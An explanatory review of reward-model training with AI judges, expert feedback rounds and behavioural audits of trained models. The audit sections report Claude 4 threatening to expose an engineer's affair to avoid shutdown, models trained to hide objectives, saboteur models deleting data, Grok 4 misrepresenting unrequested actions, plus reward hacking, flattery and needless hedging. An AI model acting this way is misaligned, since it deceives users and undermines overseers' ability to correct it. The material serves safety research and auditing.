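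### Debiased preference optimisation

Several groups have built the correction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO's loss is:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, π is the policy's probability for a response and π₀ is the starting model's. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to write the chosen response and less likely to write the rejected one. The debiased version by Xia and colleagues works as follows:

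1. The AI judge labels a large set of pairs, and also the pairs that people have labelled.
2. Each human-labelled pair gets a weight, because its responses may come from a different model. The weight is the probability that the source of the AI-labelled responses would write this pair, divided by the probability that the pair's own source would.
3. The total loss is the average DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs, plus the weighted average, over the human-labelled pairs, of the loss with the human label minus the loss with the AI label.
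4. The policy trains on this total.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to image generators and shows how it changes individual labels. If people have labelled 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, the correction multiplies each difference between a person's label and the judge's by ten. Let 1 mean that response A is better and 0 that B is better. Where the judge's label is 1 and the person's is 0, the training target becomes 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. Where they agree, the target is an ordinary label. Each correction stands in for nine similar mistakes that nobody checked, but a person's labelling error is also multiplied by ten. In addition, an ordinary label has less effect on the policy as the policy learns it, whereas a target of −9 continues to have a strong effect.

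Pham and colleagues came close to the results of full human labelling with 25% of the human labels. They warn against training the judge on the labels used for the correction. Such a judge may reproduce those labels almost perfectly, so its measured error falls towards zero even though it still makes errors on other pairs.

Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the best policy's. Under their stronger conditions, the shortfall grows no faster than:

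(1/(β·ε)) · ( √(v/N) + √(v·ν/n) + √ν · error in the weights )

Here v measures the complexity of the policies under consideration, ε measures how well the responses cover what the policy might write, and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. The middle term grows as the number of human labels falls. If the judge disagrees with people on 5% of pairs instead of 20%, a quarter as many human labels keep this term the same. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices, that both sets of pairs use the same kinds of prompt, and that the human-labelled responses include every kind of response found in the AI-labelled set. The last condition is hard to meet when the human labels come from old comparisons of a weaker model's responses.

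In their experiments, 20% of the labels came from a trusted source and the rest from a judge that the researchers had deliberately biased towards the first response, longer summaries or its own style. The judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63 to 67% of the time. The table gives win rates:

| Task and evaluator | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only, for every pair |
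|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiasing closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. On summaries, debiased DPO with trusted labels for 10% of pairs did about as well as ordinary DPO with 30%. A companion method that doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula was less consistent. Its win rate on summaries, as judged by GPT-6 Luna, fell from 68.2% to 63.5% as the share of trusted labels rose from 5% to 30%.

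The trusted labels came from the sentiment model for film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks, not from people. Both models are more consistent than a group of contractors. Each result comes from a single training run. The main comparisons don't include a policy trained only on the 20% of trusted labels, so they show that debiasing is better than mixing the labels but not how much the biased judge contributed.

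### Choosing pairs for a biased judge

Active querying and bias correction can interfere with each other. Suppose a judge favours long answers to factual questions and short answers to creative prompts, and the two biases cancel out in a random sample. If the querying algorithm scores factual questions as more informative, it will select mostly those, and the bias towards long answers will reappear.

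Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take this into account when choosing pairs. Unlike variance-based queries to people, their method chooses which pairs the AI judge labels, while people label a separate sample. It models the judge's preference as the human preference plus a bias, and scores a set of pairs by:

effective information = A − C²/D

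In this simplified form with one quantity of each kind, A is the information the pairs would give about human preferences if the judge were unbiased, D is the information they give about the judge's bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. A set of pairs with A = 10, C = 6 and D = 5 has an effective information of 2.8. Such a set might compare long, good answers with short, bad ones, where the judge's choice could reflect either quality or length. A set with A = 6, C = 1 and D = 5 has an effective information of 5.8, despite its lower A, because the overlap is smaller. The full method also gives more weight to information that would change the policy.

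Du and colleagues tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. Regret, the loss from using the learned reward to choose responses, was 29.1% lower than with the same method without the bias adjustment. However, accuracy at predicting human choices rose only from 58.21% to 58.27%, and random selection reached 58.22%. They also measured regret against a reward model fitted to earlier human votes, so it may not reflect what people would think of a policy's outputs.

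The method needs a description of the judge's likely biases before it can choose anything. Du and colleagues learned this from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels, nearly 17 times the largest human budget they tested, and did not count them in the budgets. In a simulation with 960 new labels of each kind, the adjustment made results worse when there were fewer than 960 earlier comparisons and began to help at about twice that number. A developer starting without human labels would do better to collect the first ones on a random sample.

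### When the labels cannot reveal the bias

A tempting way to avoid human labels altogether is to estimate the bias from the judge's own comparisons. If the judge seems to favour long answers, the developer adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula, fits it and subtracts it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this cannot work without a further assumption. In their model, the log odds that the judge prefers answer i to answer j are:

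qᵢ − qⱼ + c · (xᵢ − xⱼ)

Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one with log odds of 1. The elaborate answer may be better by 1 and the judge unbiased, or the answers may be equally good and the judge biased towards elaborate ones by 1. Adding any number to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from the bias leaves all the statistical model's predictions unchanged, so more of the judge's comparisons cannot separate quality from bias. In 48 sets of real judgements, changing the assumed bias made no difference to how well the model fitted the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A preference for the first answer shown is different, because the developer can swap the order and see whether the verdict changes.

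Software that fits such a model still returns a number for c, but the number comes from a built-in assumption that length and quality are unrelated. The correction helped when Xu and colleagues constructed the answers so that this assumption was true. With five cheap judges, the share of the truly best answers that the ranking placed at the top rose by 0.20 to 0.32. The correction did nothing for most of the more capable judges, which showed little bias.

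Removing the preference for length made the rankings worse where length was a sign of quality. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, the share fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Nectar's reference rankings came from GPT-4, which favours detail, so only the SummEval result shows a loss by human standards. In simulations, the correction did harm once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the settings.

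A few trusted comparisons can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues applied it only if the corrected ranking agreed with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this test never enabled a harmful correction in 60 sets of answers, though the true rate of harmful corrections could still be as high as 6%. The test was also conservative, and with 40 comparisons it enabled the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality.

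The other remedy is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. If the extra words add nothing, quality cancels out and the judge's choices measure c directly, without any human labels. Developers can do this for length or formatting, but not for a bias they have not thought of. A random human-labelled sample covers those biases too, unless the labellers share them.

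## Updating the reward model during training from expert feedback

Labels collected before training describe the starting model's outputs, so they become less useful as the policy moves away from that model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected new labels throughout training and updated a 52-billion-parameter assistant roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and compared two responses at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the older ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, trained a new policy against it and gave that policy to the crowdworkers. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so the researchers kept several versions in use at once.

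Researchers call this iterated RLHF. Lambert notes that the need for labels on the current policy's outputs (on-policy labels) is not well documented, although reports on early Claude models and Llama 2 describe several rounds of training.

### Why fresh judgements repair the proxy

Bai and colleagues first tested where their reward models failed. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one and scored its responses with both. The two reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring responses. A reward model trained mostly on mediocre responses has learned little about which of two good ones is better. Late in training, it constantly has to make that distinction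 because the policy has learned to produce high-scoring responses.

Bai and colleagues trained two policies for helpfulness with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. The first policy's comparisons were all between responses from early models. The second policy's were split equally among responses from early models, early-model responses filtered by a reward model, and responses from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain came from which responses people had judged rather than from extra labels.

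New labels help less if the labelling task leaves out good responses. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. Beyond the first turn, the models never learned how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

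*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a statistical reason why old labels go out of date. Let L(θ; π) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses written by a policy π. Training on the starting model's pairs finds the parameters θ₀ that minimise L(θ; π₀). The current policy needs the parameters θ* that minimise L(θ; π), so by definition:

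L(θ₀; π) ≥ L(θ*; π)

No real reward model reproduces human judgement perfectly, so the parameters that match it best depend on which policy wrote the responses. Suppose that the starting model's longer answers are usually its better ones. A reward model that relies heavily on length will then do well on pairs of those answers, however many pairs people label. Once training has made every answer long, length no longer separates good answers from bad ones. The reward model then has to rely on something else to fit comparisons between the new, long answers.

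### Two tasks with a stronger model as the expert

Ye and Benton apply the same idea to written feedback from experts. Their method trains the policy against a proxy, stops, collects an expert's comments on the policy's latest outputs, updates the proxy with them and resumes training. In both of their test tasks, the expert was a stronger language model:

| | Short stories | Alignment experiments |
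|---|---|---|
| Policy, and starting point for the proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training prompts | 500 | about 300 |
| Test prompts | 150 | 60 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |

For the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote a story of about 1,000 words on a topic of one to five words. Opus 4.1 wrote a detailed critique, reasoned about what score the story deserved and scored it out of 100. Its scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

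For the second, Haiku 4.5 read a real research proposal from one of two training programmes for alignment researchers and planned the best first experiment. One person had to be able to carry out the plan in about a week without making further decisions. Opus 4.5 graded the plan on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher.

Training directly on the expert's scores set the upper limit for each task. Beyond a certain point the outputs collapsed into near-repetition, so Ye and Benton chose by hand where to stop. They measure every cheaper method by the performance gap recovered:

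gap recovered = (method's score − starting score) / (score from direct training − starting score)

All these scores come from the expert. Recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points of a 39-point gap on stories and about 6 points of an 18-point gap on experiment plans.

The simplest way to save expert labour is to give the proxy the expert's grading instructions and train the policy against its scores without expert feedback. When experts checked regularly to decide when to stop training, this recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on experiment plans. Ye and Benton also tried using expert feedback to improve the policy's instructions instead of updating its weights, which recovered nothing on stories and 25% on plans.

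### Updating the proxy through its prompt

The proxy is a language model, so developers can change how it grades by changing its prompt. Ye and Benton's main version of this uses rubrics:

1. The current policy writes new outputs, and the expert grades some of them.
2. The expert model reads ten of these outputs, with its own assessments and the proxy's, and writes a rubric designed to bring the proxy's grades closer to its own. Repeating this gives 20 rubrics for stories or 10 for plans.
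3. The proxy grades a separate set of expert-graded outputs with each rubric. The three rubrics whose advantages correlate best with the expert's are used together as the reward.
4. The policy trains for 50 steps. The proxy grades each output several times and averages the results, which reduces noise.
5. The expert grades 100 new outputs. If its average score has fallen by more than one standard deviation, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise training continues from step 4.

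On stories, four rounds of updates recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert-graded outputs, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. On experiment plans, three rounds also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer expert-graded outputs than direct training, but the proxy recovered 39% with its original instructions. A developer whose proxy is already a capable model should therefore try the proxy without a rubric first.

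Very little of the expert's work went into the rubrics themselves. Take a first round on stories that lasts 350 steps:

| Purpose | Expert-graded stories |
|---|---|
| Writing 20 rubrics from ten stories each | at most 200 |
| Choosing between the rubrics | 800 |
| Seven checks for over-optimisation | 700 |
| Total | at most 1,700 |

At least 88% of the grades in this round are used for choosing and checking. The full run stayed near 3,000 grades partly because the protocol reuses old ones. Writing more rubrics requires few extra grades, since the same 800 stories can test any number of rubrics.

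Worked examples were less reliable than rubrics. Ye and Benton put five of the expert's full assessments into the prompt. The resulting proxies often correlated highly with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against them faster. Giving each story topic its own examples worked better and recovered about 35% of the gap with 5,000 graded stories. The same approach did not improve results on experiment plans.

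### Why the first prompt update helped most

The expert's scores hardly rose after the first new rubric on either task. Ye and Benton think this is because a proxy's judgement becomes harder to change by rewording its instructions once a policy has trained against it. After 350 steps, even a proxy with a newly written rubric generally agreed with the expert less than the original proxy had at the start. The later proxies also gave many stories nearly full marks, which left little difference between the stories' scores for training to use.

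A rubric specifies what the proxy should look for but does not improve its ability to find it. For example, a rubric might deduct ten points for a plot that contradicts itself. Early in training, many contradictions are obvious and the proxy catches them. The policy learns to avoid those, leaving contradictions that an 8-billion-parameter model misses even when instructed to look for them. If this is right, the proxy's weights need to be updated by training on graded examples.

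Choosing the expert's examples more carefully did not help either. From a pool of about 100 stories, Ye and Benton compared three ways of picking the few that would go into a prompt:

- at random
- the stories whose ten proxy grades varied most relative to their average
- the stories on which the proxy's advantage differed most from the expert's

None of the three methods gave a consistently better proxy, either at the start or after a round of training. The difference between two prompts written from the same stories was larger than the difference between the methods' averages. With only five to ten stories in a prompt, the wording matters more than which stories are selected, so it makes sense to write many prompts and test them.

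The second method also measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. A proxy's repeated grades of one story vary because it writes a different assessment each time, so their spread is a poor guide to whether the proxy has something to learn. Dividing the spread by the average grade also favours weak stories, so a story graded 30 with a spread of 6 ranks above one graded 80 with a spread of 12. This result therefore doesn't contradict the gains that Asghari and colleagues found from using disagreement between heads. Ye and Benton did not test selection for fine-tuning, where the proxy learns from thousands of examples.

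### Fine-tuning the proxy on expert critiques

In the second family of methods, the proxy trains on the expert's full assessments until it can write similar ones. For each story, it then writes a critique, reasons about the score and outputs it. After a fixed number of steps, the expert assesses the latest outputs, the proxy trains on those assessments and the policy continues training from its current state.

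Ye and Benton tested three schedules on stories. The totals below assume three updates, which is consistent with the savings they report. If 3,000 graded stories were one-fiftieth of what direct training needed, direct training used about 150,000.

| Schedule | First batch | Each update | Steps between updates | Total | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 50,000 | 100% |
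| Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 22,500 | about 80% |
| Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 7,500 | about 80% |

The heavy schedule therefore needed a third as many expert grades as direct training, and the ultra-light schedule needed a twentieth as many. The policy wrote 64 stories per step, so in 2,000 steps of the ultra-light schedule the proxy would score 128,000 stories and the expert would read about 6% as many. The light schedule used three times as many grades as the ultra-light one and achieved much the same result. Ye and Benton attribute the shortfall in both mainly to unstable training in later rounds, and think better settings might prevent the instability.

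On experiment plans, fine-tuning the reward model recovered the whole gap with about a tenth as many expert grades as direct training. Even the lighter of two schedules, which started with 3,000 grades and added 1,500 every 250 steps, recovered all of it.

The large first batch is necessary because a little fine-tuning makes the proxy worse. On stories, its agreement with the expert fell at first and rose above the original level only with more examples and several passes over them. A developer with a few hundred expert assessments would do better to put them into a rubric.

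These schedules include no checks for over-optimisation. Fine-tuned proxies were robust enough to be updated at fixed intervals, and the length of the interval made little difference. A developer who still wanted to check for this with 100 expert grades every 50 steps would need 4,000 more grades over 2,000 steps, which would cut the ultra-light saving from 20-fold to about 13-fold.

### Written feedback and bare scores

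Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the heavy schedule. It had a single output for the score, like a standard reward model. In every round, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert on the current stories, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

Training the proxy using the expert's written critiques without the scores worked much better. The proxy reads a story and the expert's critique, then writes its own assessment and score. Ye and Benton discard any assessment that mentions the critique and train the proxy to produce the rest from the story alone. With the same data as the ultra-light schedule, this recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the proxy also saw the expert's scores. An expert could therefore write comments without scoring the stories.

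A likely reason is that a critique identifies what the expert objected to, while a score does not. A story might get 45 because of a clichéd ending, a confused plot or flat dialogue. The proxy has to infer the fault from many scores, and may instead learn a feature that only correlates with bad stories in the current batch. The policy can then change that feature without fixing the fault.

However, some of the difference in robustness may come from reasoning rather than data. The proxies trained on words wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the one trained on scores gave a number straight away. A fairer comparison would use a proxy that also reasons in writing but learns only from the expert's scores.

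Earlier work used written feedback to train the policy directly. In *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a model revises its output in response to a comment, then trains on the revision. Its developers describe preference labels as "low-resolution" by comparison. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) reports matching the performance of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on summarisation with 20% of the samples. If the feedback is used to train the proxy reward model instead, one critique can influence the scores of thousands of outputs that no expert will read.

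### What a human expert might change

Nobody has yet shown these savings with human experts. Opus supplied the feedback, wrote the rubrics and graded the final outputs, so the gap recovered measures how well a policy learned Opus's preferences. Its instructions for grading stories included a dislike of clichés and of explicit philosophical musings. A group of human experts would be less consistent, and many would write shorter critiques.

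In the experiment-plan task, the policy, proxy and expert were all Anthropic models. Similar training may already have given Haiku some of Opus's preferences, which would help explain why the proxy did so well on this task without feedback. Haiku might share fewer preferences with a human expert.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice on each of the two tasks. They found that the differences between methods were larger than the variation between runs, though runs with identical data could still diverge considerably. The contrast between 35% and 80% on stories is therefore probably real, but a difference of a few points, such as 35% against 39% on plans, could be due to variation between runs.

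### Over-optimisation across repeated rounds

Repeating the cycle reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled 1,000 comparisons in each round. The proxy's scores moved closer to the ground-truth reward with every round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

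Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Some of this advantage comes from quantity, since by the fourth round a pooled proxy has 4,000 comparisons and one trained on the latest batch has 1,000. But the proxy trained on the latest batch did much better than the first round's proxy with no more labels, so using more recent comparisons also helps. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) likewise found that a mixture of old and new preference data produced a better policy than either kind alone. With the smaller proxies, Wolf and colleagues found no clear benefit from averaging proxies from different rounds instead of pooling their data.

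Where each round's policy started mattered just as much. Restarting from the original model each round was the most robust option. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average ground-truth reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies improved results steadily but did not fix the worst runs.

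Ye and Benton continued training from the latest policy and still closed the gap, probably because they updated their fine-tuned proxies before the policy had gone badly wrong. They too found over-optimisation hard to reverse. They also restarted training from the original Qwen3-8B with the proxies from different rounds. The second- and third-round proxies each closed the full gap on their own, but the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the starting model's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well while the policy was close to the starting model, but only the later two still did after several hundred steps. If training goes wrong, a developer can therefore keep the latest proxy and restart, which takes more computing but no further expert feedback.

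Some of the gain from training in rounds comes from updating the KL penalty rather than from new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* moved the penalty's reference point to the latest policy after each stage. In one run on summaries, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model. Also retraining the reward model on the same comparisons, reweighted, raised it to 71.7%. A study that changes the penalty while adding fresh labels may overstate the labels' value if it credits them with the whole improvement.

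*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can entrench a proxy's errors. The policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns from, but standard training ignores this influence. In a small simulation, the reward model kept training on true rewards, but only for the latest 50 outputs. The policy approached the best possible behaviour and then drifted away. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one helped substantially. Large proxies trained on pooled data should be less prone to this problem.

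Gauthier and colleagues correct for this by adjusting each score according to how retraining has just changed it. In its simplest form:

adjusted score = new score + γ · (new score − old score)

where γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose response A scored 8 before the latest update and 6 after it, while response B went from 5 to 5.5. With γ = 0.5, A's adjusted score is 5 and B's is 5.75, so training favours B. A score that has just dropped sharply is probably still too high. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, a version of this correction for preference labels won 55% of the comparisons with standard iterated RLHF that had a winner, but 46% of all comparisons were ties. A version that used the true preferences to measure the proxy's errors won 63%, which a developer could match only by collecting more labels.

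Retraining a reward model on known exploits also has limits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model against a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. They listed the habits the counselling model had learned that exploited the reward model, such as asking several questions in one reply, and added about 15,000 pairs targeting those habits to the original 30,000. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against the retrained reward model found mostly different exploits, and its score on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell.

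No psychologist judged the new pairs, though. The preferred response in each pair showed none of the listed habits and had scored highly under the old reward model. Any fault missing from the list could therefore appear in the preferred responses, and the new reward model would learn to favour it. The experiment shows the weakness of updating a proxy using its own scores, but is weaker evidence about fresh expert judgements like those Ye and Benton collected.

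Baldo and colleagues had better results when they left the reward model unchanged and corrected its scores during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent outputs and could add one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A second model checked every output for the listed habits and subtracted half a point for each one it found. The final benchmark score on counselling was 3.80, compared with 3.37 for the reward model alone, and on creative writing it was 60.5, compared with 54.8. Without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The method needs no new human labels, but it can penalise only habits that a language model identifies as faults, and only once they have begun to spread.

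## Behavioural audits of the trained model

Fresh expert judgements correct a proxy reward model only on the kinds of output the experts see. In a behavioural audit, auditors look for other kinds of output by putting the trained model in situations that training may have covered poorly.

Some faults survive training because the reward never measured the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their training to avoid harm used chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But when Anthropic assessed Claude 4 during training, the models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents. In one scenario, a model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down.

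Other faults remain because they are rewarded in training, such as InstructGPT's needless hedging or the flattery in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The proxy's scores cannot reveal these faults. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing separately from fixed tests for known risks and from monitoring during training and deployment.

### Random spot checks

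The simplest audit is to draw outputs at random and have people read them. If the model fails on a share p of its outputs, the chance that n random outputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean reviews, with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −log 0.05, which is 2.996. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews without a failure, or 5,000 hours of work at ten minutes per review. If one review finds a failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 reviews with only that one failure to support the same claim.

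These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also applies only to the kind of use sampled, so 30,000 clean chats would have given no evidence about whether Claude 4 would blackmail an engineer when acting as an agent.

Sparse checks work well for faults that are common and easy to fix. If a model hedges needlessly in 5% of its answers, 59 random reviews have a 95% chance of including an example. The delay causes users some irritation, and the developer can fix the fault with clearer criteria and new labels. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, 1,000 reviews have less than a 10% chance of including an example. Until the fault is found, a service that produces ten million outputs a day would fail 1,000 times a day. A developer might accept that if each failure is a useless answer, but not if each one deletes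 a customer's files.

The most serious faults can be even rarer. In four cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described an offline simulation. Anthropic later searched its records for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A random sample of 30,000 flagged transcripts would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of the four. People would have had to read about 4.8 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the AI reviewer recognises events of that kind, but it might miss other kinds.

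A targeted audit is more likely to find a fault because it stages situations in which the fault is likely to occur. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 outputs overall, but once in ten when told that a newer model will replace it. Running that scenario 29 times gives the same 95% chance of seeing the fault as reviewing 30,000 random outputs. However, somebody has to think of the scenario first, and the failure rate within it does not show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

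### The auditing game

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults, so nobody can say which ones an audit missed. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a study at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a known fault into a model and asked other researchers to find it.

Researchers invented 52 reward model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They first trained a model on documents that presented these biases as research findings, then on responses that exploited most of them. The model also exploited the remaining biases, although it had not been trained to exploit them. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

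Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the responses, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They also tested the model's behaviour directly, for instance by having it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, since it had learned to conceal the objective only when answering as the assistant.

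The game shows that people can find a fault that a reward model would score highly. It is weaker evidence of how much the extra access helps, because only one team lacked it. The training data also contained documents that described the biases. When a policy learns a bad habit from an ordinary reward, auditors have no such description, only many responses that scored well.

Anthropic later ran a similar game with a lightweight version of the audit it uses before releasing models. A human auditor and an AI auditing agent had to pick out three saboteurs from five models. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when Anthropic's own staff used them, but generally behaved well otherwise, so a random sample of customers' conversations would have shown little. Anthropic concluded that such an audit can catch an overt saboteur, though the test was basic because none of the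 three had learned to hide what it was doing.

### Automated auditors

Expert teams are expensive, and developers now use AI agents for much of the work. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an early investigator agent, working alone, succeeded at the auditing game in 13% of runs. The success rate was 42% when another step pooled the findings of many runs.

The most widely used tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic describes a pipeline in which people and models take turns:

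1. People write seed instructions, each describing a situation and what to probe in it.
2. An auditor model acts out the situation. It writes the user's messages, invents tools for the target model and makes up their results. If an approach leads nowhere, it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on traits such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.
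4. People read the most interesting transcripts and revise the seeds.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs developed Petri's successor, *Inspect Petri*, with the red team of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds.

For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds once on every target model, and three judge models scored all the transcripts. That made 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. A person who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need about 60 hours to read those for one target. Because each seed runs only twice per target, the audit can miss infrequent faults. If a seed brings out a fault in one attempt in ten, two attempts have a 19% chance of showing it.

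Other tools divide the work differently. With Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, a person describes one behaviour and a pipeline generates a set of tests for it. The non-profit laboratory Transluce uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train investigator agents to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour in the target model. In all these tools, people still decide what to look for, and a model usually grades the results.

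There is little evidence on how well AI judges' grades match people's. When Anthropic released Bloom, it compared AI judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus could be between about 0.75 and 0.92. A high rank correlation means that the worst transcripts will mostly appear at the top of the list, which helps a person choose what to read, but the judge and the person may still disagree about which behaviour is acceptable. Adding judges, as Petri 2.0 does, averages out some noise but not the confident errors that AI judges tend to share.

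The remaining human work is mostly at the start and end of an audit. Anthropic says that most of the time spent on seeds goes into listing behaviours and situations that might matter, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. People then drop the redundant or unclear ideas, try the rest on a few models and read the transcripts to check that the auditor did what they intended. They also interpret the results. Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users, and the researchers found the pattern behind it only by reading the transcripts. The model took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the user asked.

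Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models. How often a trait appears depends on how many seeds encourage it, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. A model that deceives users in 2% of audit transcripts may do so far more or far less often in ordinary use.

### How much automated auditors find

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the auditing game into a benchmark. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour they made four models, two trained on documents describing it and two on example conversations. One model in each pair received stronger training against confessing. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted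 as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus text for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus opening words forced on the model's response | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

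The top three tools used a helper model to write many different prompts at once. These tools were no better than chat alone when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools, although sparse autoencoders had been important in the original game. The investigator often left a useful tool unused, could not separate evidence from noise or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. A skilled person might therefore get more out of the same tools.

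The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared with stronger training against confession. A policy that learns a bad habit from its reward is trained on examples of the behaviour rather than descriptions of it, so the models trained on conversations are probably the better guide to what an audit would miss after RLHF. However, ordinary RLHF does not usually train a policy to deny its faults.

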